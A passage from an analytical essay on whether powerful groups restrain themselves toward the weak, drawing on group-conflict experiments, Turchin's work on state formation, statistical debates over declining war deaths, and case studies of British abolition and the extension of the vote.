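In December 2012, the city council voted to fly the British flag over City Hall on only 18 days a year, and months of violence followed. In *Inter-Group Conflict and Cooperation*, the same researchers compared gifts in two neighbourhoods before, during and after the worst of the riots (Silva and Mace, 2015). Average gifts fell by about £1 during the riots. Gifts to people's own schools fell the most, by £1.23, and recovered afterwards, which is the opposite of what the theory predicts. But the study had only 228 gifts, 49 of them from before the riots, and the drop in gifts to people's own schools could be due to chance.

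Research in other war zones has been more favourable to the theory. In Burundi, people who had suffered more in the civil war were more likely to give money to an anonymous member of their community. In Georgia and Sierra Leone, teenagers who had experienced war shared more equally with their own group than with others. During the war between Israel and Hezbollah in 2006, elderly Israelis became more likely to reject unfair offers from one another. Silva and Mace point out that none of these experiments paired people with the enemy. The anonymous community member in Burundi might have been Hutu or Tutsi, so the result could reflect greater kindness to everyone.

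Other experiments examine how people treat an out-group that cannot retaliate. Cacault, Goette and colleagues (2015), in *Do we harm others even if we don't need to?*, divided students in Lausanne into groups of three. Members of some groups could use their money in four ways. They could keep it, or put it into a project that doubled it and shared the result within the group. They could also choose a project that paid their group the same but took the extra money from another group. The last option destroyed the other group's money and gave nothing to anyone.

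Out of 30 units, students put about 9 into the harmless project, 5 into the one that took from the other group and 1 into pure destruction. Of the 33 who used the project that took from others, 17 later said they had wanted to harm the other group. In the inequality, G is zero here because the harmless project paid just as well. V, R and S are close to zero, so choosing to take from the other group suggests a negative a. In an earlier version of the game, where both groups could harm each other, players mostly chose the peaceful project, perhaps because they feared retaliation.

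One reason to doubt this result is that students may try a destructive option because it is on the screen, just as people in dictator games may give partly because giving is the only thing they can do. Still, it is striking that membership of groups formed minutes earlier, and marked only by coloured shirts, was enough. The result also suggests that the unusually generous offers to powerless responders that Handgraaf and colleagues observed may not extend to members of another group.

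Böhm and colleagues made the most direct attempt to separate altruism from parochialism, in five studies with 1,121 people. Earlier research had compared how much people gave to members of their own group and to outsiders. That comparison cannot show whether selfish people favor their own group, because they keep everything in both cases. Böhm and colleagues therefore measured altruism by having people divide money between themselves and a member of their own group. They measured parochialism separately, by having people divide money between a member of their own group and an outsider, with nothing at stake for themselves.

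Among German students, German football fans and Americans, more altruistic people were also less parochial, with correlations of about 0.4 to 0.6 between altruism and fairness to outsiders. Among the Nyangatom, a people in Ethiopia who often fight their neighbours, the correlation was almost zero. Love of one's own group did not go together with hostility to others in any of the samples. In *Parochial Altruism*, Rusch, Böhm and Herrmann (2016) similarly mention a study in which general kindness did not predict favouritism toward one's own group.

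Some people are both altruistic and parochial, and they matter in a conflict. Supporters of the rival football clubs Borussia Dortmund and Schalke 04 could pay to help their own side while harming the other. Those with both traits paid the most, as did Democrats and Republicans with both traits in the United States. But the two traits, together with age and sex, accounted for only 12% of the variation in what the football fans paid and 4% among the Americans.

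Exposure to war did not increase altruism and parochialism together. Among the Nyangatom, 54% of people living near the border had recently taken part in violent conflict, compared with 16% of people further inland. Those near the border were more altruistic but no more parochial. Perhaps those inland hated the enemy just as much, since nearly everyone in both places put their own group first. Americans, by contrast, became slightly more parochial but no more altruistic when they faced a group they saw as a serious rival.

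Parochialism varies with the rival, which conflicts with the original model's assumption that a person is either hostile to all outsiders or tolerant of them all. This variation is somewhat encouraging for weak outsiders, because if people mainly turn against groups that threaten them, they may be indifferent to a weak and distant people instead of hating them. That indifference stops protecting the weak once they have something the strong want.

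### States that grew by fighting

In cultural group selection, customs and institutions spread because the groups that have them outlast other groups, absorb them or are copied by them. This does not require a gene for altruism. An army whose soldiers do not rob one another, or a kingdom whose courts settle feuds, may beat a rival whose people are just as brave but less organised. The losers may then adopt the winners' institutions, because they are forced to or because they want to avoid another defeat.

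Peter Turchin, who studies history with mathematical models and large databases, uses this idea in his blog post *Aliens* to explain why a person's risk of dying by violence has fallen over thousands of years. He argues that people learned to cooperate in ever larger societies, which suppressed violence among their own members. Wars between societies grew bigger, but each person became less likely to die in one.

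Wars can become bloodier while each person's risk of dying in one falls. If 100 tribes of 1,000 people each lose 5 members a year to raids, the yearly risk of death from raids is 0.5%. If the tribes merge into two kingdoms whose war kills 300 people a year, that war is bloodier than any tribal raid, but the yearly risk falls to 0.3%.

The evidence for this history comes largely from comparing societies. Currie, Turchin and colleagues (2020), in *Duration of agriculture and distance from the steppe*, mapped the largest societies of Africa and Eurasia over 3,000 years. Large societies were more common where people had farmed for longer and in places closer to the Eurasian steppe, the grassland from which mounted nomads raided their neighbours. The natural productivity of the land made no difference. They used distance from the steppe as a stand-in for the intensity of war, which they think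 pushed societies to grow.

Seshat, a database that Turchin helped to found, covers more features of past societies. In *Tempo and Mode in Cultural Macroevolution* (2021), Turchin and Gavrilets review its results and conclude that the most important large changes came from dealings between states, including war and competition but also exchange and selective imitation. In his 2025 book, *The Great Holocene Transformation*, Turchin takes up the same question on a larger scale, asking why 99.9% of people now live in large societies organised as states.

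Critics have found serious problems with some of the data. In 2019, the Seshat team published a study in *Nature* on whether belief in gods who punish wrongdoing came before or after large societies. Other researchers showed that it had treated such beliefs as absent when information was missing, and the team retracted the paper in 2021. That study was not about war, but records are thin for small societies in general, and large states must be compared with those societies.

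Distance from the steppe may reflect more than exposure to war, because horses, goods and new techniques also travelled across the grassland. A map of large societies also does not show how their members treated one another, since a state can grow because its people cooperate or because its army terrifies its subjects. Turchin's explanation for the growth of states is plausible, but showing that war also made states treat their own people gently would require separate evidence.

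### People outside the boundary

Turchin does not expect the peace he describes within states to extend to everyone. In *Aliens*, he argues that wars between culturally different peoples are much more likely to end in atrocity and genocide than wars between similar ones. Most people are reluctant to kill other people, but they find it easier to treat strangers with very different customs as less than human, and war can then become what he calls "a program of pest extermination".

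His main example is the European conquest of the Americas. Disease killed a large part of the population. Europeans enslaved some of the survivors and massacred others, and most of those who remained lost their religion and language. The Europeans came from large, organised states with laws that protected their own subjects, and these states' ability to cooperate made them more dangerous to outsiders.

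Turchin wrote the post to ask what would happen if humans met an extraterrestrial civilisation. In the Soviet science fiction of his youth, any species able to travel between the stars had also developed an advanced social order and would be kind. Turchin rejects this strong form of the claim about maturity. He argues that aliens who evolved under similar pressures would have no need to dehumanise us, because we are not members of their species. When a reader replied that we probably have nothing they would want, Turchin called the Earth "a piece of prime real estate". The reader answered that there should be many similar planets without inhabitants, which would be easier to settle.

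He also considers aliens who hold all life sacred. They might still be appalled by how we run the planet and decide to reduce the human population to 500 million or force us to share our wealth. A benevolent agent may not show restraint, because it can have its own idea of what the weaker party's welfare requires.

All this is speculation based on the history of a single species, as Turchin partly admits. But the argument applies to people too. Selection through warfare can explain why members of a group refrain from robbing one another, and why allies do the same while they need each other's soldiers. It offers no comparable reason to spare a weak people outside the alliance, since they are the easiest to defeat and the winning group gains their land.

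### Absorbing the defeated

One reply is that defeated people can pay taxes, grow food and serve in the army, so states that absorb their enemies should outgrow states that exterminate them. Selection between states would then favour mercy toward the defeated. Rome, for example, made citizens of its Italian allies, and in AD 212 it extended citizenship to nearly all the free people of its empire.

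This happened often enough to be an important part of the history of large states. But most of the Italian allies won citizenship after taking up arms against Rome in 91 BC, and the Roman historian Cassius Dio thought the emperor granted citizenship in AD 212 to collect more tax. The defeated had leverage in both cases. Absorption is usually a form of Olson's tribute, except that the conquered may eventually join the group and gain the protection its members have.

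The advantage of absorbing a conquered people over exterminating them can also be short-lived. If a people of 100,000 absorbs 50,000 others, it has 150,000 at once. If it kills them and settles their land instead, it has to grow by half to reach the same size. Bowles notes that foragers living in peace can increase by more than 2% a year. At 2%, growing by half takes about 20 years, and at 0.5% it takes about 80. A fast-growing people whose farmers need land therefore loses little by driving the inhabitants out, while a slow-growing empire has good reason to keep them.

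In evolutionary models where the winners absorb the losers, the winners do not become more benevolent toward them. Choi and Bowles tried a version in which the winners kill fewer of the defeated and the winning fighters have children with the survivors. This version favoured parochial altruists even more strongly, because the fighters fathered the next generation.

*The demography of human warfare can drive sex differences in altruism* (Micheletti, Ruxton and Gardner, 2020) presents another model, in which victory can favour altruism unrelated to fighting. In a closed group, helping one relative raise children often leaves less room for another relative's children. Winning a war opens up places in the defeated group, so the winners' relatives compete less with each other and gain more from helping. If the winners take a share s of those places, the effect is proportional to s(1 − s), so it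 is greatest when winners and losers divide the places equally and disappears when the winners take them all. Mixing with the defeated can therefore make altruism more common, but the altruism in this model goes only to members of one's own group.

Absorption can still greatly benefit the descendants of the defeated. Once they speak the same language as the conquerors, marry into the same families and serve in the same army, the habits that protect insiders also protect them, and after a few generations nobody may remember the difference. But the conquerors decide whom to admit, and those they admit often lose their own culture. Absorption does not protect a people whose labour the conquerors do not need, or whom they regard as too foreign to join them.

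## Whether violence and exploitation fell as societies advanced

If large states suppress violence among their own people, as Turchin argues, the risk of a violent death should have fallen as states grew. The idea that progress brings peace is much older. In 1858, two years after the Crimean War and decades before the world wars, the English historian Henry Thomas Buckle wrote that the decline of war "must be evident, even to the most hasty reader of European history". The statistician Pasquale Cirillo quotes Buckle in his part of *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, and argues that the data still show no such decline.

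### Pinker's case

In *The Better Angels of Our Nature* (2011), the psychologist Steven Pinker made the modern case that violence has declined. He first compares societies with and without a state. *Scientists battle over whether violence has declined over time* (Bower, 2017) reports his calculation that war killed an average of 524 people per 100,000 each year in 27 recent stateless societies. States such as the Aztec empire and twentieth-century Russia lost at most about half that share, even with two world wars.

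Pinker also argues that European homicide rates fell by a factor of ten to fifty from the late Middle Ages to the twentieth century. Great powers have rarely fought each other since 1945, a period historians call the long peace, and he thinks other kinds of armed conflict became less deadly after the Cold War. He adds that slavery, judicial torture and other cruelties declined.

He names five main causes, most of which have a place in the inequality:

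| Cause | How it should reduce violence | Term it affects |
|---|---|---|
| A state that controls the use of force | It punishes attackers, so people have less need to strike first or take revenge | S |
| Commerce | Other people become worth more alive than dead | V |
| The growing influence of women | Societies admire male violence less | a, or norms |
| Literacy, travel and mass media | People can imagine the lives of those unlike them | a |
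| Reasoning | People find it harder to justify privileging their own interests | Norms |

Even an agent that didn't care about the weak at all would respond to the first two causes. The other causes could protect people who have nothing to offer and no one to defend them.

The trends also concern different relationships. Homicide rates mostly describe violence between people who live under the same government, while the long peace is between states that could badly hurt one another. Homicide could fall and the peace could last without the strong becoming any gentler toward people who have no leverage.

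### How long a peace must last before it counts as a trend

Trends in war are hard to detect because wars differ so much in size. In *Trends and fluctuations in the severity of interstate wars* (2018), Clauset tested whether the long peace could be due to chance. His later chapter, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (2019), explains the method and covers 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003, with battle deaths ranging from 1,000 to 16.6 million in the Second World War.

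The sizes of these wars fit a power law above about 7,000 deaths, with the chance that a war kills at least x people proportional to x^(−0.53). Wars that kill at least ten times as many people are therefore only about 3.4 times as rare. Clauset writes that if Americans' heights followed a power law with the same average as now, 180 million Americans would be 17 cm tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building. Someone walking past them in a line would see long runs of tiny people and might wrongly conclude that giants had died out.

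Clauset called a war large if it was in the deadliest quarter of the 95 wars he studied, which meant at least 26,625 battle deaths. The world had 19 large wars from 1823 to 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only 5 from 1940 to 2003, or one every 12.8 years. To see whether chance could explain the difference, he simulated many alternative histories. He kept each war's starting date but drew its size at random from the historical sizes, so the chance that a war would be large never changed. In 62% of the simulations, there were 5 or fewer large wars over a period at least as long as the one after 1940. He estimates that the post-war pattern would have to last another 100 to 140 years before chance became an unlikely explanation.

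Cirillo and Taleb (2015), in *On the statistical properties and tail risk of violent conflicts*, studied 565 conflicts over two thousand years, including civil wars and the mass killings of some dictatorships. Conflicts that killed at least 5 million people were 93 years apart on average. If they occur at random at that rate, the chance of sixty years without one is e^(−60/93), or 52%. Cirillo and Taleb think the historical record understates the danger because it is too short to include the worst wars that could happen. They estimate that the true average toll of a very deadly conflict is about twice the average in the record.

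These results are compatible with a real change. Cirillo and Taleb say their data neither support nor rule out a change in the underlying risk. Large wars became half as frequent after 1940, but Clauset could not distinguish even this drop from luck with his method. *Decline of war or end of positive check* (2020) cites several other studies that found a possible break in the pattern around 1950 or 1965, although one also found possible breaks in the 1830s, 1910 and 1994.

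In his 2019 book, *Only the Dead*, the political scientist Bear Braumoeller distinguished between how often states fight and how deadly their wars become. He found that the rate at which states used force against each other did not fall after 1945 until the Cold War ended. He also found no good evidence that wars had become less likely to escalate. He attributed much of the variation to international orders, which are groups of states that accept common rules and are led by one or more great powers. Members of the same order fight each other less, but rival orders may be very dangerous to one another.

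Even if the long peace is more than luck, it is mainly peace among near equals. Nuclear powers can destroy each other, so R is enormous, and rich trading partners have a large V to lose. During the same period, the United States fought in Vietnam and the Soviet Union fought in Afghanistan, both against much weaker opponents.

### What to divide the deaths by

Whether war has become less deadly also depends on whether one counts total deaths or deaths as a share of the world's population. In eighth-century China, a rebellion led by the general An Lushan killed perhaps 13 million people. The Second World War killed about 73 million, by the estimate Cirillo and Taleb use. But the world had about 240 million people at the time of the rebellion and 2.3 billion in the 1940s, so the rebellion killed 5.4% of humanity, compared with 3.2% for the world war.

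The estimated death toll of the rebellion is very uncertain. Historians long relied on Chinese tax censuses, and the recorded population may have collapsed partly because fewer officials were left to count people. Cirillo and Taleb think the true toll could be a tenth of the estimate, or about 0.5% of humanity.

Pinker prefers to compare deaths as a share of population. Cirillo and Taleb object that this inflates ancient wars, and they endorse the psychologist Robert Epstein's question of why anyone should be content with a decline that is only relative. Clauset objects that dividing by world population assumes that doubling the population of Canada would make a war in Yemen bloodier. He adds that the world's population has grown so fast in the past 200 years that this method nearly always makes violence appear to fall.

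The share of people killed indicates how much danger an average person faced, and the total indicates how many people suffered. But neither measures restraint, which depends on what the stronger side could have taken. A nuclear state that kills 100,000 people in a war may have shown more restraint than a band that kills 20, if the state could have killed millions more and the band killed everyone it could reach.

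The share of people killed can also fall simply because societies get bigger. In *Annual War Deaths in Small-Scale versus State Societies Scale with Population Size*, Falk and Hildebolt (2017) compared chimpanzee communities, 24 human societies without a state, and countries that fought in the two world wars. Larger populations lost more people in total but a smaller share. Falk told Bower that "there is safety in numbers", but that small societies are no more violent than states.

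Pinker replied that population could not explain everything. Eight of the small societies lost about 4% to 8% of their people a year, while no country in either world war lost more than about 2.5% a year. The Soviet Union lost nearly 1% a year in the Second World War and India almost none, mainly because India was far from most of the fighting. But the world war figures include only soldiers, not the many millions of civilians who died.

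Oka, Kissel and colleagues (2017), in *Population is the main driver of war group size and conflict casualties*, examined fighters and deaths separately. Across 295 societies, they found that the number of fighters is roughly

W = 0.1 × P^0.86

where P is the population. Because the exponent is below 1, the number of fighters grows more slowly than the population. A society of 1,000 people would have about 38 fighters, or 3.8% of its members, while a country of 100 million would have about 760,000, or 0.8%.

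Deaths per fighter, by contrast, rise with the number of fighters. Across 430 conflicts, deaths were roughly 0.04 × W^1.18, where W is the number of fighters. A conflict with 100 fighters would kill about 9 people, and one with 100,000 would kill about 32,000. Oka and colleagues think civilians account for much of this increase. The Biafran war in Nigeria involved about 150,000 fighters, but about a million people died, mostly civilians, as food supplies and public health collapsed.

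Oka and colleagues argue that small societies look more violent only because anthropologists observed them during wars, while many of the states in the data were at peace. After adjusting for size, they found no significant difference between small societies and states that were fighting or had military service, either in the share of people involved in conflict or in how deadly it was.

Their data do not fully separate the effect of size from that of having a state. When they analysed small societies and states separately, the exponent for fighters was 0.96 in both, so the share of people who fight hardly falls with size within either group. Most of the difference was between the groups, with a multiplier of 0.08 for small societies and 0.02 for states. These estimates are very uncertain because they include only 18 small societies, but they are compatible with an effect of political organisation.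 Gat suggests such an effect in his comments to Bower, since states conscript a small part of the population and often send it to fight far from home.

### Armed conflict and forced labour now

The newest figures are less encouraging than those available to Pinker in 2011. According to Uppsala University's *UCDP* (2026), a report on a leading database of armed conflict, 65 conflicts in 2025 involved at least one state, the most since the data begin in 1946. Eight were between states, also a record, up from two in 2023. Organised violence killed about 244,600 people in 2025. The war between Russia and Ukraine killed 94,700 of them, more than three times Clauset's threshold for a large war.

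Organised violence killed about 3 of every 100,000 people in the world in 2025, still far below Pinker's average of 524 for societies without a state. The figures are not fully comparable, since the modern count leaves out deaths from hunger and disease, and the small societies in Pinker's sample may have been unusually warlike. But these problems would have to be enormous to explain the whole difference.

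A rise in the killing of civilians bears more directly on restraint. Conflict researchers call the deliberate killing of civilians by a government or an organised armed group "one-sided violence". *Conflict trends* (Rustad, 2026) reports that deaths from such violence rose from 14,200 in 2024 to 76,500 in 2025, mainly because of Sudan. A paramilitary alliance captured the city of El Fasher in Darfur, and extensive massacres of civilians followed. By then, the city's people had little means of resistance, and no third party stopped the killers. Neither this one terrible year nor the few quiet years before it are enough to establish a trend.

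Exploitation is harder to count than killing. *Global estimates of modern slavery* (2022), by two United Nations agencies (the ILO and IOM) and the human rights group Walk Free, put the number of people in forced labour in 2021 at 27.6 million, or about one in every 290 people. Another 22 million were in forced marriages. The ILO says the combined total was 10 million higher than in its estimates for 2016. Five years is too short to show a long-term trend, and changes in how researchers find victims may explain part of the rise. Still, forced labour clearly continued after legal slavery ended, even in a much richer world.

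### Fairness toward strangers

Counts of deaths and forced labourers say little about motives. Experiments and surveys can tell us more.

In 2010, the anthropologist Joseph Henrich and colleagues published results from games with about 2,100 people in 15 populations, from Hadza foragers in Tanzania to residents of a town in Missouri. Average gifts in the dictator game ranged from 26% to 47% of the money. The researchers measured a community's involvement in markets by the share of its food that people bought rather than grew, hunted or gathered. When this share was 20 percentage points higher, offers in the games were about 2 to 3 points higher. The researchers estimated that a follower of a world religion, such as Islam or Christianity, in a community that bought all its food would give about 23 points more in the dictator game than a follower of a local religion in a community that bought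 none.

This is some of the best evidence that one part of maturity goes with better treatment of people who cannot retaliate. But the recipient was an anonymous member of the same community, not a foreigner or an enemy. Henrich and colleagues think markets spread norms for dealing fairly with strangers, and these norms may not cover people outside the market. Comparing communities also cannot easily show whether trade makes people fairer or fair people trade more easily.

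Evidence of change over time is rarer. In 2022, the psychologist Mingliang Yuan and colleagues combined 511 American studies, conducted between 1956 and 2017, in which 63,342 strangers played games such as the prisoner's dilemma. Cooperation rose slightly over the six decades. The United States became richer and more urban over the same period, but also more unequal, and almost anything that rose steadily would correlate with the increase in cooperation. Players in these games also usually have equal power, so we can infer little from the result about restraint toward the weak.

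In 2025, the economists Alexander Cappelen, Benjamin Enke and Bertil Tungodden published a survey of moral universalism, the extent to which people treat strangers the same as members of their own groups. About 64,000 people in 60 countries said how they would divide hypothetical money between a member of one of their groups and a stranger. Their answers varied widely within and between countries, and people with more experience of democracy tended to be more universalist. This fits the idea that institutions can lead people to care more about strangers.

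However, a survey at one time can't show whether universalism has grown, and respondents lost no money by being generous because the money was imaginary. The measure also doesn't show how much people care. Someone who divides money equally between a neighbour and a foreigner may value both highly or be indifferent to both. In the inequality, an equal division suggests that *a* is the same for both recipients, but it could be close to zero.

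### Enemies who can no longer resist

The treatment of defeated enemies is a more direct test. Basava (2025), in *Social complexity is not strongly predictive of indiscriminate killing of wartime enemies*, collected descriptions of war in 73 societies. She divided enemies into eight groups, by sex and four age ranges, and scored each society by how many of these groups it tended to kill. A society that killed only young men scored 1, and one that killed everyone, including infants, scored 8. She compared these scores with a measure of social complexity that combined population, levels of government and political centralisation.

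More complex societies did not clearly spare more or fewer enemies than simpler ones (estimated effect −0.13 points, 95% interval −0.83 to 0.58). In 33 of the 73 societies, warriors at least sometimes killed people of every age and sex. Societies that expanded by conquest scored about one point higher than others, but this difference could also be due to chance.

Societies without states also developed their own limits on violence in war. Basava notes that among the Mae Enga of Papua New Guinea, rules protected women, children, refugees and the wounded. These rules developed within a system of exchange and compensation between clans, so warriors had a reason to preserve relations with people they might soon trade with. European norms that protected civilians generally did not apply to colonized peoples.

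Basava chose societies for which she could find good descriptions, so her sample is not random. She also left out wars between nation-states from 1914 onward, so her study could miss a recent improvement or decline. An earlier study of 42 societies found that centralised ones were more likely to kill women and children, while a still older one found that societies with more advanced farming killed fewer captives. This research gives little support to the claim that societies spare more of their helpless enemies as they become more complex. None of it covers farmed animals, which have even less power to resist.

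### Technology, wealth and institutions

The evidence for a decline in violence is strongest within states, weaker for relations between states of similar power, and weakest for the treatment of people without leverage. Institutions probably explain much of the decline within states. The criminologist Manuel Eisner estimates that England had more than 20 homicides per 100,000 people a year in the late Middle Ages, but one or two by the eighteenth century. Most of this fall came before industrialisation made ordinary people much richer and before doctors could save many of the wounded. The courts that replaced private revenge fit the timing better, although literacy and changing ideas of honour may also have helped. Wealth alone clearly does not keep homicide low, since the United States is richer than most of western Europe but its homicide rate is several times higher.

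Courts and police can protect people who have no leverage. A rich man has reason to leave a poor neighbour alone if the state will punish an attack, even if the neighbour can neither reward nor hurt him. In the inequality, the state raises S for the poor man. This protection depends on the state's willingness to act for him, and it does not restrain the state itself.

Wealth may matter more between countries. Bower reports Gat's view that peaceful economic competition among industrial nations has made war rarer and less deadly over the past two centuries. A country that depends on skilled work and trade can lose a lot by attacking a customer, and it often gains little from extra land. But this gives little protection to a poor population whose land has oil or metal that a richer country wants.

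Technology can also make strong states more careful with one another. Nuclear weapons have probably discouraged war between the states that have them. India and Pakistan, both nuclear-armed, fought in 2025 but stopped after a few days. These weapons don't protect countries that have neither their own nor a nuclear-armed ally, and they increase the number of people who could die if restraint fails. Cirillo and Taleb point out that a war in ancient Italy could not have hurt anyone in Australia, whereas a modern war could reach people everywhere.

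Institutions can make a government more dangerous to people it does not protect. Basava notes that centralised states have more resources and organisation for extermination campaigns than small societies do. The officials, records and transport that help a government keep order can also help it find and kill people it wants to remove.

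## Abolition, the vote and the laws of war

Statistics on dozens of societies rarely show why any one of them showed restraint. We can learn more from cases in which people argued openly about giving up an advantage. Britain abandoned the slave trade and then slavery. European elites let poorer men vote. Governments signed treaties to spare prisoners and civilians, and sometimes complied. From 1945 to 1949, only the United States had nuclear weapons, and it did not attack the Soviet Union.

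### Whether slavery had stopped paying

In 1807, Parliament banned British subjects from trading in slaves. In 1833, it voted to free about 800,000 people in British colonies. The enslaved had no votes, and British traders and planters made money from their labour, so these decisions look like benevolence.

Eric Williams, a historian who later became the first prime minister of Trinidad and Tobago, disagreed. In *Capitalism and Slavery* (1944), he argued that Britain's sugar colonies had been declining since American independence and British industry no longer needed them. Manufacturers wanted free trade and cheap sugar, while the planters depended on tariffs that kept sugar expensive. If Williams was right, G had shrunk and Britain gave up something no longer worth keeping.

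The historian Seymour Drescher replied in *Econocide* (1977) that slavery was still valuable to Britain in 1807, and that public pressure forced the government to destroy a profitable business. Figures in Kaufmann and Pape's *Explaining Costly International Moral Action* (1999) support him. British ships carried 52% of the slaves transported between 1791 and 1805, British colonies produced 55% of the world's sugar in 1805–1806, and both shares were rising.

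A review essay in The New York Review of Books concluded that *Econocide* undercut a vital part of Williams's thesis, but that Drescher could have distinguished more clearly between the colonies' profits and the defects of their economies. Williams's argument fits 1833 better than 1807, because by 1833 British sugar was losing ground to Cuba and Brazil. But it was losing ground partly because Parliament had cut off the planters' supply of new slaves.

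### What Britain gave up

Kaufmann and Pape estimate that abolition and the campaign against other countries' slave traders cost Britain an average of 1.78% of its national income each year from 1808 to 1867. About 5,000 Britons died in the campaign, mostly from disease. For comparison, rich countries' foreign aid without commercial conditions averaged 0.23% of their income from 1975 to 1996.

Patrols, diplomacy and courts made up only 0.05 percentage points of the total. Most of the rest was income that Britain gave up, including 0.55 points from the slave trade and 0.54 from exports to the West Indies. These figures are less certain, because they depend on how much Britain would have earned if it had continued the slave trade. The items in the table add up to 1.95 points, not the stated total of 1.78. The difference equals the entry for lost exports to West Africa, which may overlap with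 the entry for the slave trade. Even if the true total was half as large as stated, it would be a very large sacrifice.

The patrols themselves achieved less than they are famous for. Marginal Revolution's *The British War on Slavery* (2025) reports that they used more than 14% of the navy's fleet at their peak around 1850, captured some 1,600 ships and freed about 150,000 people. But slavers still carried an average of 525,000 people across the Atlantic each decade from 1811 to 1850. The trade shrank sharply only after Brazil, the largest remaining market, passed a law against it in 1850, just after British warships had entered Brazilian harbours and burned slave ships there.

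Britain used force more readily against weak states than strong ones. It searched Portuguese and Brazilian ships without permission, but gave way in 1841 when the United States objected to British officers boarding ships that flew the American flag. In 1858, it stopped patrolling Cuban waters after the United States again reacted angrily. *Myths and lessons of liberal intervention* concludes that liberals should use force sparingly, even for a good cause.

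### The people who made Parliament act

Kaufmann and Pape write that most Britons thought slavery was immoral by the middle of the eighteenth century, but almost nobody acted against it until the 1780s. In the inequality, a was above zero for many people but too small to make them act.

Most of the campaigners were Dissenters, Protestants such as Quakers, Baptists and Methodists who worshipped outside the Church of England or were drifting away from it. They believed that God punished nations as well as individuals, and many saw the loss of the American colonies in 1783 as a warning. They also resented the Church and the aristocracy, which barred them from universities and many public offices. Both also supported the planters in the West Indies, who persecuted Dissenting missionaries. Kaufmann and Pape therefore describe the campaign as mainly an effort to reform England, and think that concern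 for distant foreigners alone would never have sustained it.

If people give up slavery because they fear God, their motive resembles fear of a third party, so it belongs under S. But concern for the victims is still part of the explanation, because Dissenters had to believe that slavery wronged enslaved people before they could expect God to punish England for it. Otherwise, they might have worried only about sins such as adultery and drunkenness. Some supporters also acted against their financial interests. In 1789, 769 cutlers in Sheffield petitioned against the slave trade although they expected to lose exports to Africa.

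Dissenters were never close to a majority. In 1807, the three largest Dissenting groups made up about 3.5% of adults, and the abolitionists had only about 30 firm supporters in the House of Commons. The abolitionists succeeded because other politicians needed them. By 1792, about 390,000 people had signed petitions against the trade, equal to nearly a fifth of the number of adult men. Conservatives who feared demands for wider reform could support abolition to appear responsive without changing who ruled Britain. The Whigs, the more reform-minded party, found abolition easier to pass than their other proposals. Kaufmann and Pape call this a "saintly logroll", in which politicians with no strong moral commitment back a moral cause because its supporters are useful to them.

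The Dissenters gained much more power in 1832, when a reform of Parliament gave many of them the vote. They then made up about 21% of the electorate, enough to decide close elections. In 1833, abolitionists presented 5,020 petitions with nearly 1.5 million signatures, almost twice the number of voters in Britain. Parliament responded by emancipating the slaves, but it paid £20 million to the slave owners and nothing to the slaves, who had to keep working for their former owners as "apprentices". Another round of petitions ended this system in 1838.

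Most enslaved Africans therefore benefited from a power they lacked themselves, which was British voters' ability to punish a government for failing to help them. The voters used this power partly out of concern and partly for reasons of their own.

*In the Cause of Humanity* (2021) gives more weight to events outside Britain. It describes a growing international consensus against slavery, especially from the mid-1840s, and a network of treaties that allowed states to enforce it. Kaufmann and Pape, by contrast, find that foreign activists had little effect on British policy. Both accounts can be right, because British voters may have sustained the campaign while treaties gradually made it easier for other governments to join.

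### Revolts by the enslaved

The enslaved also had some leverage. In 1791, they rose against their owners in Saint-Domingue, a French Caribbean colony and the world's largest sugar producer. French officials freed them in 1793, partly to win their help against invaders. Britain tried to conquer the colony and withdrew in 1798 after losing more than 10,000 soldiers, mostly to disease. Napoleon sent an army to regain control in 1802, but it also failed. The colony declared independence as Haiti in 1804.

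In Haiti, resistance ended slavery whether or not anyone in Paris cared about the slaves. France was still more powerful than Haiti after independence, and in 1825 it sent warships and demanded 150 million francs to compensate the former slave owners and other colonists.

Haiti's effect on Britain is harder to judge. The revolutions in France and its colonies frightened British conservatives into opposing every reform, which delayed abolition for more than ten years. But Haiti also showed that plantations full of new captives were dangerous, which gave Parliament a selfish reason to stop importing more. Kaufmann and Pape mention Haiti only briefly, so they may underestimate the effect of this fear.

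A revolt in Jamaica in 1831 had more obvious effects. Planters' militias killed hundreds of black people, burned Methodist and Baptist chapels and tried to court-martial two missionaries. This outraged the British public just before the elections that brought in a reforming Parliament. In 1832, the abolitionist leader Thomas Buxton warned the House of Commons that the colonies faced civil war unless slavery ended. So even a failed revolt could raise both the expected cost of resistance, R, and British concern for the rebels.

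### A promise the poor would not believe

In 1830, at most 3% of English people could vote. Over the next century, nearly every adult in Britain gained the vote, although the rich had good reason to expect poorer voters to tax them. *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?* (Acemoglu and Robinson, 2000) argues that elites extended the vote to avoid revolution. They could have given the poor money instead, but the poor would have expected the payments to stop once the danger passed.

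For example, suppose each poor person earns 10 a year. The rich can pay each of them at most another 6, because heavier taxes would drive production out of the taxed economy. If the poor revolt, they seize the country's wealth but destroy part of it, which leaves each of them with 13 a year. With a discount factor of 0.9, poverty without payments is worth 100, revolution 130, and a democracy that makes the full payment every year 160.

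But the poor can revolt only in some years, perhaps during a slump or after a lost war. In the other years, the rich have no reason to pay. If q is the chance that revolution is possible in any future year, the most that the poor can expect from rulers who keep power is

160 − 54(1 − q)

The 54 is the present value of receiving 6 in every future year. If q is 0.2, the poor can expect about 117, so they prefer revolution, which is worth 130. The rich then have to give them the vote, which lets the poor set taxes in quiet years too. If q is 0.7, the poor can expect about 144 without the vote, so temporary payments are enough to prevent revolution. The rich can keep power whenever q is above 4/9, or about 0.44.

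Surprisingly, the poor may be less likely to win the vote if they are well organised, because they can then threaten the rich often enough to make promises of future payments believable. Acemoglu and Robinson use this to explain why Germany's rulers introduced welfare programmes but kept most political power in the late nineteenth century, when the country had Europe's largest socialist party. Full democracy came only after the army collapsed in 1918.

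This is the same commitment problem that Fearon found in war. Acemoglu and Robinson shared the 2024 Nobel prize in economics with Simon Johnson. The Royal Swedish Academy of Sciences (2024) writes in its background to the award that their wider theory also explains why societies may choose institutions that are bad for them as a whole.

The model's assumption that elites cannot take the vote back is too strong. France gave all men the vote after the revolution of 1848, but in 1850 it removed 2.8 million of them from the rolls, and Louis Napoleon seized power the following year. Voters can defend the vote more easily than a promise of payments, because they can form parties and elect governments that protect it, but they can still lose it if they cannot resist a coup.

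### Testing the fear of revolution

The British prime minister Earl Grey told Parliament in 1831 that he wanted to prevent the need for revolution and was "reforming to preserve, not to overthrow", which supports the theory. But politicians may exaggerate a danger to win support, so we need other evidence.

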